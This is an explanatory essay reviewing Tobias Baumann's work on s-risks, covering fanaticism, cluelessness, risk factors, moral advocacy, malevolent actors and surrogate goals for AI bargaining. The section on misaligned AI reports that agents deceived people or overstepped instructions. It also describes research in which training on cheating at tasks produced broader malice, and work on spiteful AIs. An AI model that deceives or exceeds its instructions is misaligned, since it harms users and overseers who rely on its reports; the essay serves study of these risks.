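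Outside the book, Baumann wrote in 2020 that there is a fine line between taking expected values seriously and falling for this kind of reasoning. In Sentientism's *S-Risks with Tobias Baumann*, he says s-risks are not a Pascal's mugging, because a large-scale moral catastrophe doesn't seem far-fetched to him.

One way to resist the mugger is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but the Center for Reducing Suffering thinks the overall probability of an s-risk is too high to ignore. This seems right if that probability is 0.001, since plenty of sensible people take precautions against dangers with a 1 in 1,000 chance.

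But the chance that someone's work will prevent an s-risk is much smaller. Suppose 50 people manage to reduce the probability from 0.001 to 0.00099. Together they have a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an s-risk, and each person's share is 1 in 5 million. Someone who ignores one-in-a-million chances would ignore this work while still taking s-risks seriously. But if individuals apply this rule, the members of a very large group could each decide not to act, even if together they had a good chance of preventing a catastrophe. Fanaticism is therefore a better objection to staking one's whole career on s-risks than to having a society devote some resources to them.

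Baumann can also avoid fanaticism by making a weaker claim. He writes that he doesn't need very extreme scenarios, only a class of plausible ones that are significantly worse in expectation than, for example, wild animal suffering on Earth. But the less he relies on enormous values of S, the closer he gets to the first row of the table, where s-risk work comes out barely ahead without dilution and behind with it.

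Rozas grants that nobody has yet found a good alternative to expected value theory that avoids fanaticism. The problem therefore affects many other longtermist priorities.

### Work that makes things worse

The calculations so far have assumed that work on s-risks reduces them, but it could also increase them. Rozas reports that Baumann sees this danger in moral circle expansion (extending moral concern to more kinds of beings), because it might provoke conflict or spread the wrong values. S-risk work could therefore do great good or great harm, and a larger S increases the size of both.

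With S at 1,000,000, the expected suffering from an s-risk is 1,000 units. A project that is certain to cut the probability by 1% prevents 10 units. If it instead has a 51% chance of cutting the probability by 1% and a 49% chance of raising it by 1%, it prevents only 0.2 units on average. If those odds are reversed, it adds 0.2 units. A project that reliably cuts the probability of the status quo future by 1% prevents 0.007 units, so the uncertain project's expected gain or loss is almost thirty times as large.

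This is a reason to prefer s-risk projects with little potential for harm, even if other projects could achieve more. It also means we may have to distinguish a 51% chance of success from a 49% chance, and it is doubtful that anyone can.

### Cluelessness

Cluelessness is being unable to tell whether an action's long-run effects are good or bad on balance. In his 2020 essay, Baumann treats this kind of uncertainty as the main argument against longtermism, but he doubts that it makes long-term work entirely futile. People could at least save and invest money until better opportunities appear.

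DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, argues that the problem is much more serious. His argument has three premises:

- To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, we need a reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it a higher expected value.
- If our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no such reason. Neither action is better, and they are not equally good either.
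- Our understanding is in fact that coarse. We can picture many possible outcomes only vaguely, and others have never occurred to us. DiGiovanni calls this "unawareness".

He concludes that impartial concern for total consequences gives us no reason to prefer any action to any other.

One option can be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to another. Suppose reasonable estimates of a project's value run from −10 to +15, and doing nothing is worth 0. Some estimates make the project better than doing nothing, and others make it worse. If the two options were exactly equal, adding a sure benefit of 1 to the project would make it the better option. Here, the addition only moves the range to between −9 and +16, which still includes values above and below 0.

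One common objection is that unknown good and bad effects should cancel out, since we don't know which outweigh the others. DiGiovanni replies that not knowing this is no reason to assume an exact balance. Learning of one new consequence should change what we expect of the others we have missed, which breaks the symmetry. Another objection is that the argument proves too much, because it would also apply to everyday choices, whose effects we never fully foresee. He answers that we understand the relevant mechanisms much better in simpler problems. When judging what is impartially good, people have repeatedly discovered considerations that turned an apparently good action into a bad one.

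That second answer gives a good reason to trust our judgements less, since our record is poor. But to show that those judgements carry no usable information, DiGiovanni also needs the claim that any way of weighing them against our ignorance would be arbitrary.

A commenter on *Cluelessness* suggests carrying on with our existing plan, because no other action has better support if we are clueless, and the plan is still the best one if we are not. DiGiovanni would say that this overlooks other values. Rules against dishonesty and virtues such as compassion can still guide us if we are clueless, and they may give us reason to do something different.

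In *Reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* (2025), one of several replies, Vinding doubts that we are completely clueless but asks what would follow if we were. Suppose someone gives 95% weight to a view that counts all consequences and 5% to a view that counts only those we can realistically assess. If we were completely clueless, the first view would give no guidance, so the choice would depend on the second. DiGiovanni objects that different limits on which consequences count can lead to opposite conclusions. For example, donating to the Humane Slaughter Association may look good over a short period but bad over a longer one, if it raises the price of meat from larger animals and this leads to more suffering among wild animals.

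In *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* (2025), Vinding appeals to character, using the example of a general who can stop soldiers from torturing people on a large scale. He thinks a compassionate person would stop them, whatever the effects in a million years. He also thinks that being virtuous can include being effective, so someone who can save either 10 or 1,000 chickens from being boiled alive should save the 1,000.

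Both replies give reasons to reduce suffering, but neither gives much support for focusing on the worst futures. The general can see the victims, whereas we can't see the victims of a future s-risk. If we consider only consequences we can assess, we may exclude the futures that make S so large, though we would still include an s-risk that began soon enough. In one of Vinding's toy models, 99% of the value we can influence lies within the next 700 years.

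A third essay, Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026), is more useful to Baumann. Vinding rejects the rule that one action is better than another only if every reasonable estimate agrees, because a single outlier could then block the comparison. He suggests that justification comes in degrees. One of his measures divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. The project above has a midpoint of 2.5 and a half-width of 12.5, so it scores 0.2 against doing nothing. Adding the sure benefit of 1 raises the score to 0.28. Vinding thinks that research and building up flexible resources can be justified this way.

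DiGiovanni replies that the ends of such ranges are themselves hopelessly vague. If the project's lower estimate could just as well be −20 as −10, its midpoint could be negative. The philosopher Jesse Clifton points out a different flaw, that adding the same background consequences to both options can reverse their ranking. Vinding answers that the all-or-nothing rule has worse implications, and that the arguments for some strategies are much better than those for others.

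Vinding had entered the essay in a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the competition attracted 76 entries and that Vinding's came joint second. Elliott Thornley won with an argument that even imprecise estimates can rule out some actions, because a random mixture of other actions would do better on every estimate. Clifton found the argument neat but noted that an action can pass this test by being best on one estimate while looking terrible on others. The three judges, who included Clifton and DiGiovanni, did not significantly change their minds, and they withheld the top prize of up to $50,000.

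How someone deals with cluelessness affects whether they should prioritize s-risks. DiGiovanni notes that people who set aside the consequences they are clueless about should arguably work on near-term problems. Those who think we should form a best guess about everything can keep Baumann's calculation, but they have to account for every speculative consideration they can find, including the ways their work might backfire.

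### Biases on both sides

Baumann thinks several cognitive biases lead people to underrate s-risks. Very bad futures are depressing to think about, so we may dismiss them out of wishful thinking. Scope neglect makes it hard to respond emotionally to very large numbers. Because of proportion dominance, people feel that helping 10 victims out of 10 is more important than helping 10 out of 100. Similarly, reducing suffering from 10 units to 0 can seem more worthwhile than reducing it from 100 to 90. This biases people toward pursuing a suffering-free future over preventing an s-risk.

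Other biases could mislead people who already worry about s-risks. There is a pessimism bias as well as an optimism bias, and Baumann doesn't know which is stronger overall. The illusion of control may lead people to overestimate their influence over the far future. Baumann also warns of belief digitisation, the habit of treating probable claims as certain. A story about the future that needs five independent assumptions, each 80% likely, has only a 33% chance of being true. Sceptics can make the opposite mistake and treat a probability of 0.001 as zero.

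Baumann suggests that people with a talent for abstract, interdisciplinary research have a comparative advantage in s-risk work, because few others can do it. He may be right, but the argument flatters the readers he most wants to persuade, so they should be wary of it.

### Baumann's verdict

In the 2020 essay, Baumann endorses moderate but not strong versions of longtermism, the suffering focus and the worst-case focus. He does not favour focusing exclusively on worst cases. Further work on s-risks seems valuable to him, "but not orders of magnitude more valuable than other work."

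In the book, as Rozas summarises it, he is more assertive. He argues that if s-risks are not very unlikely, preventing the worst outcomes is one of our most important priorities under any plausible version of expected value theory, though he adds that long-term effects are hard to predict. The two positions are compatible, because something can be among our most important priorities without being vastly more important than the rest.

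Still, the cautious version fits his other views better. If an s-risk would be a million times worse than today and nothing diluted our influence, s-risk work would be more than a thousand times better than work on the status quo future, which is the kind of gap he denies. He must therefore think that an s-risk would be much less than a million times worse, or that dilution and the difficulty of the work remove most of the advantage. Either way, the size of s-risks alone does not justify putting them first, and the argument also depends on finding work that is likely to reduce them.

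## What the book proposes to do, and how the proposals hold up

Because nobody can predict which s-risk, if any, will come about, Baumann looks for risk factors rather than basing his recommendations on particular scenarios. Risk factors are conditions that make s-risks more likely or more severe without being s-risks themselves. Doctors similarly treat high blood pressure without knowing which patients would otherwise have had a stroke. But doctors have records of millions of patients, while Baumann has to infer his risk factors from history and argument.

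Baumann gave an early list of risk factors in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks* (2019). One is advanced technology, especially the ability to settle space, because technology sets the upper limit on how much suffering a civilisation can cause. Another is a lack of prevention, since people may not know about s-risks, may not care, or may skimp on safety because they are racing against competitors. The last two are weak security against bad actors and polarised values. The 2022 revision, which appears to be the book's seventh chapter, replaces these two with malevolent actors and "conflict and hostility".

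Baumann guesses that a world with all four factors would be more than four times as bad as a world with one, because strengths in one part of society can make up for weaknesses in another. For example, if few people care about suffering but politics produces fair compromises, even weak concern may secure some safeguards that require little sacrifice. If each factor tripled the risk, to use an illustrative number, a world with all four would be 27 times as risky as a world with one, and removing any one factor would cut the risk by two-thirds. It would then make sense to work on whichever factor is easiest to change.

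Dangerous conditions are not always obvious. Baumann thinks a world in which defence is much easier than attack, which many people would welcome, might be worse for s-risks than one with strong offensive weapons, because nobody could deter a regime from tormenting beings inside its own territory.

### Moral advocacy

In *How can we reduce s-risks?*, Baumann (2021) writes that the values of future decision-makers are arguably the most fundamental influence on how the future will go. According to Rozas, the book gives more attention to moral advocacy than to political reform. The main proposal is moral circle expansion. If people in power care about suffering regardless of the victim's species or physical make-up, they are less likely to build an economy that depends on it.

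Later generations could undo this work unless something locks the new values in. Advocacy is urgent if a lock-in is near, but otherwise advocates could spend more time learning what works.

Baumann also warns that the best advocacy for helping animals now is unlikely to be the best for preventing s-risks. A campaign for larger cages helps hens directly, but its long-term value depends more on whether it persuades people to take all sentient beings seriously. He expects some overlap between the two kinds of advocacy, because concern for neglected beings is a good rule of thumb in both the short and long term.

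His main worry is backlash. A confrontational movement could turn the public against its cause, perhaps permanently, or become one side in a severe conflict. He also notes that greater compassion might increase deliberate harm. Extortion is one way this could happen, since threatening to torture artificial minds is pointless unless somebody powerful cares about them.

Rozas finds the worry about backfire controversial because the bad scenarios seem much less plausible to him than the good ones. He is probably right, but Baumann only wants advocates to be thoughtful and avoid needless controversy. They would lose little by doing so, even if backlash is unlikely.

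Some psychological evidence supports his caution. *Why Moral Advocacy Leads to Polarization and Proselytization*, by Abeywickrama, Rhee and colleagues, compares people who argue for their existing views on moral grounds with people who use practical arguments. It links moral advocacy to more extreme attitudes and a stronger urge to convert others. These effects are on the advocates themselves, so the study is better evidence that a movement may radicalise than that the public will turn against it.

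Baumann would also promote suffering-focused ethics, partly to offset the dangers of a larger moral circle. People who care about artificial minds might otherwise want to create as many happy ones as possible and accept some miserable ones. But people with other values may respond by promoting their own more strongly, and the two efforts could cancel out.

### Better politics

Polarisation makes fair compromises harder and conflicts worse. In the 2021 essay, Baumann mentions voting reform, public service broadcasting, citizens' assemblies and compulsory voting as possible remedies. Rozas reports that the book also considers gradually replacing presidential systems with parliamentary ones, which might make conflict and instability less likely.

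Political reform could reduce s-risks only indirectly. It has to improve politics, the improvement has to last until the dangerous technology arrives, and the better institutions then have to protect beings who may have no vote. Factory farming thrives in stable parliamentary democracies such as Denmark and the Netherlands, so good institutions seem more useful against conflict than against indifference. DiGiovanni points out in the *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* that many people already work on polarisation for other reasons, so this work is less neglected than most s-risk work.

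Baumann's legal proposals are more specific. Laws against extortion work fairly well today, and he wants researchers to find out how they could keep working in radically different conditions, such as conflicts between AI systems. International conventions could ban the use of AI to make threats. He also wants a coherent system of space governance before large-scale settlement begins.

Baumann would ideally like technology to be distributed so that no single actor could cause an s-risk, though he admits it is hard to see how. This aim also conflicts with law enforcement, because an authority strong enough to stop every rogue actor could become the permanent global dictatorship he fears.

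### Keeping malevolent people from power

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, observe that dictators with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits were involved in some of the greatest catastrophes in history. With advanced technology, such people could do far more damage. Althaus and Baumann propose developing tests of malevolence that people cannot cheat, and using them to screen candidates for positions such as head of government or chief executive. They also suggest selecting against psychopathic and sadistic tendencies, though with extreme caution, if parents can one day choose embryos for high intelligence.

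A screening test would have to be very accurate. Suppose that 1 in 100 candidates is malevolent and the test is right 95% of the time, for malevolent and non-malevolent candidates alike. About five out of six people who fail it would not be malevolent. If malevolence is more common among people who seek power, say 1 in 10, about two-thirds of those who fail would be malevolent. Wrongly rejecting some good candidates might be justified if it stops a tyrant, but a ruler who controlled the examiners could also use the test to exclude rivals.

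The test remains the main obstacle. A later Effective Altruism Forum post, *Reasons for optimism about measuring malevolence*, describes the 2020 proposal as popular but reports little progress since.

### Whether to halt AI

Baumann does not propose stopping technology. Rozas reports his view that nobody can realistically halt technological progress, so the best we can do is keep it from outpacing safety and ethics. His 2021 essay also leaves out attempts to stop progress altogether because they could provoke a backlash. Another reason, suggested in a footnote to his 2019 essay, is that s-risks depend on what a civilisation does once its technology is mature, so the order in which inventions arrive matters less for s-risks than for extinction.

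Some AI safety researchers disagree about halting AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes that countries halt dangerous advances in AI until development can proceed safely, while keeping today's safe applications available. The proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is mainly concerned with catastrophes such as human extinction.

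This is much narrower than stopping all technology, so Baumann's objections apply to it less strongly. Its value for preventing s-risks depends on how people use the extra time. A halt that ended with the same rivalries and indifference to artificial minds would mostly postpone the problem.

### Misaligned AI

Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. A misaligned AI could cause incidental s-risks, for instance by simulating minds that suffer. METR, which evaluates AI models, found in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions when tasks were hard. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

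Baumann favours what he calls worst-case AI safety, technical work aimed specifically at preventing s-risks. In *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*, he divides this work into two tasks. One is to ensure that an advanced AI does not create suffering as a means to its goals. The other is to prevent disastrous conflicts by giving others no reason to threaten what the AI cares about and by ensuring that the AI does not carry out such threats itself.

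Baumann suspects that avoiding a few terrible outcomes is easier than giving an AI all of humanity's values. Work on avoiding them is also likely to stay more neglected, because companies have a commercial reason to make AI do what customers want but little reason to pay for safeguards against s-risks.

One commenter on the post doubts that the two kinds of work differ much, because alignment methods could serve many goals, just as a search engine uses the same algorithms for unrelated queries. Someone replies that people could in principle align an AI with the goal of preventing s-risks, but in practice will choose human values or some economic goal. This seems right, though the objection still shows that worst-case safety may depend on the success of ordinary alignment research.

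Lukas Gloor, who helped develop the concept of s-risks, argues that alignment work lowers some s-risks and may raise others. An AI with goals very different from ours might have little interest in creating minds like ours. Better alignment makes that failure less likely but could make a "near miss" more likely. For instance, an AI might learn to fill the galaxy with humanlike minds but misunderstand what makes their lives good.

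The discussion under Baumann's post includes a reply to this argument. A completely misaligned AI is not a safe alternative, because it could also cause suffering as a by-product or fight other AIs. And since companies will try to align their systems anyway, more research might turn near misses into successes. Gloor himself concludes that the overall effect is hard to determine and probably smaller than that of work aimed directly at s-risks. He recommends combining the two so that together they make successful alignment more likely and s-risks less likely. That is more sensible than opposing alignment research, because opponents could not stop companies from doing it.

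### Cruel rulers and cruel machines

Alignment offers no protection against an owner who wants to cause suffering. A perfectly obedient AI would give a sadistic dictator more reliable help than human officials, who can refuse orders or rebel. Protection has to come from keeping such people out of power and away from advanced AI systems. For this reason, DiGiovanni includes better security and coordination in AI laboratories among the more promising targeted measures.

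An AI could also acquire malevolent traits of its own. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes the Center's contribution to research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave maliciously in general. The Center's researchers found that training a model on examples of cheating at tasks can cause this. They also led work on "inoculation prompting", a simple way to steer what a model learns from such training. Anthropic later found that the technique worked against both the cheating and the wider misalignment.

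The Center has also studied whether AIs become spiteful when trained on games in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. In such games, hurting an opponent is as good as helping yourself, and an AI might go on hurting others in situations where both sides could gain. The Center had not published those results by the end of 2025. In its *Summer Update 2026* (2026), it says it has decided to narrow its experimental work to malevolent personas.

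This research has a great advantage over most s-risk work because people can test its proposed remedies now. But a remedy that works on today's chatbots might not work on an AI powerful enough to cause an s-risk.

### Conflict between AI systems and surrogate goals

The most original proposal is the surrogate goal, a goal added to an agent so that threats target that goal instead of what the agent's makers care about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann coined the term in a 2017 post.

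In that post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Alice wants to survive and Bob wants her money. Alice makes herself also care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. If she refuses to pay and he carries out the threat, he makes the sphere and Alice stays alive. Few humans could change their goals like this, but developers might be able to build such a goal into an AI.

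An illustrative calculation shows the benefit. Suppose an AI gives in to 90% of threats and loses 50 units each time. It resists the other 10%, and the threatener then does 1,000 units of harm. The table gives the expected loss per threat.

| Situation | Harm from threats carried out | Cost of giving in | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No surrogate goal | 100 | 45 | 145 |
| All threats target the surrogate goal | almost 0 | 45 | about 45 |
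| 3 in 10 threats still target the original goal | 30 | 45 | 75 |

The AI must give in to threats exactly as often as it did before adopting the surrogate goal. If it resisted more threats against the surrogate goal because it knew they were harmless, threateners would go back to the original target. If it gave in more often, it would lose more resources and attract more threats. The surrogate goal makes a failed extortion attempt much less destructive, but it doesn't stop extortion.

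The proposal works only if threateners believe that the agent really cares about the new goal, and Baumann acknowledges that this is hard to achieve. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, he notes that people usually infer someone's values from their behaviour. An AI could convince them by spending resources to prevent platinum spheres, but this would be wasteful. If it saved those resources by ignoring the spheres until somebody made a threat, its concern would be hard to believe. Letting others inspect the AI's goals directly could solve this problem.

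Private information is another difficulty. A threatener may know that the original target is unusually easy for them to harm, and so prefer to threaten that target. Developers could make the surrogate goal a more attractive target, but the AI would then be easier to extort.

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first experiment on surrogate goals. They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens a language model's user, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly harmless one. In one scenario, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. It threatens either to spend money spreading rumours about him or to burn the same amount of its own money. They wanted the model to give in equally often to both kinds of threat.

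Simply instructing the model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Training it further on suitable responses worked much better, as did using three separate prompts. With these, the model first checked whether the text contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote it as the corresponding ordinary threat, and finally responded to the rewritten version without seeing the original. Hiding the original matters because the model may be less likely to give in if the text shows that the threat is harmless.

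The researchers also checked for side effects with 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. The three-prompt method had the fewest side effects overall, changing the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for further training.

These results are encouraging but cover only a narrow part of the problem. The models were old, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and could only give in or refuse. Several had to be told not to give in to pointless threats, such as a threat to bake pineapple pizzas. Above all, the experiment included no threateners who could choose a target, so it did not test whether anyone would find the surrogate goal credible.

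Surrogate goals belong to a wider class of "safe Pareto improvements", changes to how agents bargain that leave every party better off whatever their original strategies were. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) gives the example of two AIs that agree to abide by the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one, without either having to accept the other's idea of a fair deal.

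The parties may still refuse to take part. Once failure does less harm, each side has a reason to demand more, much as insured people may take greater risks. An AI might therefore agree only if it can verify that the other side has not raised its demands. The parties might also insist on different improvements, which would create a new conflict.

DiGiovanni thinks advanced AIs will probably use these methods without our help, but he worries that someone might rule them out by mistake. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its goals without human approval. If a war then killed all the humans, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult anyone. Developers may reasonably hesitate to allow this, because the AI itself might have to judge whether the exception applied.

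The Center on Long-Term Risk has begun testing whether current models make commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements. It is also preparing proposals for AI companies. In mid-2026, it said "very limited capacity" had constrained its progress, and only one of its eight summer fellows was working on the subject.

### Mistreatment of artificial minds

AI systems could also be victims. If they can suffer, alignment does not solve the problem, because an AI that does exactly what its owner wants could still be miserable. Baumann proposes including artificial minds in the moral circle and ensuring that laws against cruelty cover all forms of suffering. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has gone further and called for a global moratorium on research that risks creating artificial suffering. Like the proposed halt on superintelligence, this would restrict one line of research without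 stopping technology as a whole.

All of these measures require some way to tell which systems might be sentient. A model's own reports are weak evidence, because developers can train it to affirm or deny that it has feelings. We could overlook real suffering, or we could mistakenly protect machines that feel nothing, which would use up resources and might keep people from shutting down a dangerous system.

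Researchers have started to work on this question. Rethink Priorities' *2025 results* (2025) describes a new framework for studying digital minds. New York University's Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy hosted a workshop for Rethink Priorities with experts from major AI laboratories to inform a forthcoming "Digital Consciousness Model". Such work could help developers decide when precautions are worthwhile, even if it cannot settle which theory of consciousness is correct.

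### Building a lasting movement

Since all these proposals might be mistaken, Baumann sees a strong case for making capacity building a main priority. Capacity building means putting future people who care about suffering in a better position to reduce it. He wants a stable community with healthy norms, good connections and better knowledge, and thinks it would be a mistake simply to convert as many people as possible.

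The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Strategic plan* takes a similar approach, partly inspired by patient philanthropy, the practice of saving resources for better opportunities later. The Center wants to keep its research open-ended and avoid focusing too narrowly on scenarios such as a rapid takeover by a single AI. This is sensible if we have decades to learn, but a movement that is still preparing will have waited too long if AI soon fixes the values that will govern the future.

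Both main organisations are small. In its *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025), the Center for Reducing Suffering sought $200,000, all from individual donors, and announced a second round of its introductory fellowship on s-risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk sought $400,000 for 2026. Its executive director and his successor as head of research both left in 2025, and it had to cut back its community building. In a field this small, keeping experienced people may matter as much as recruiting new ones.
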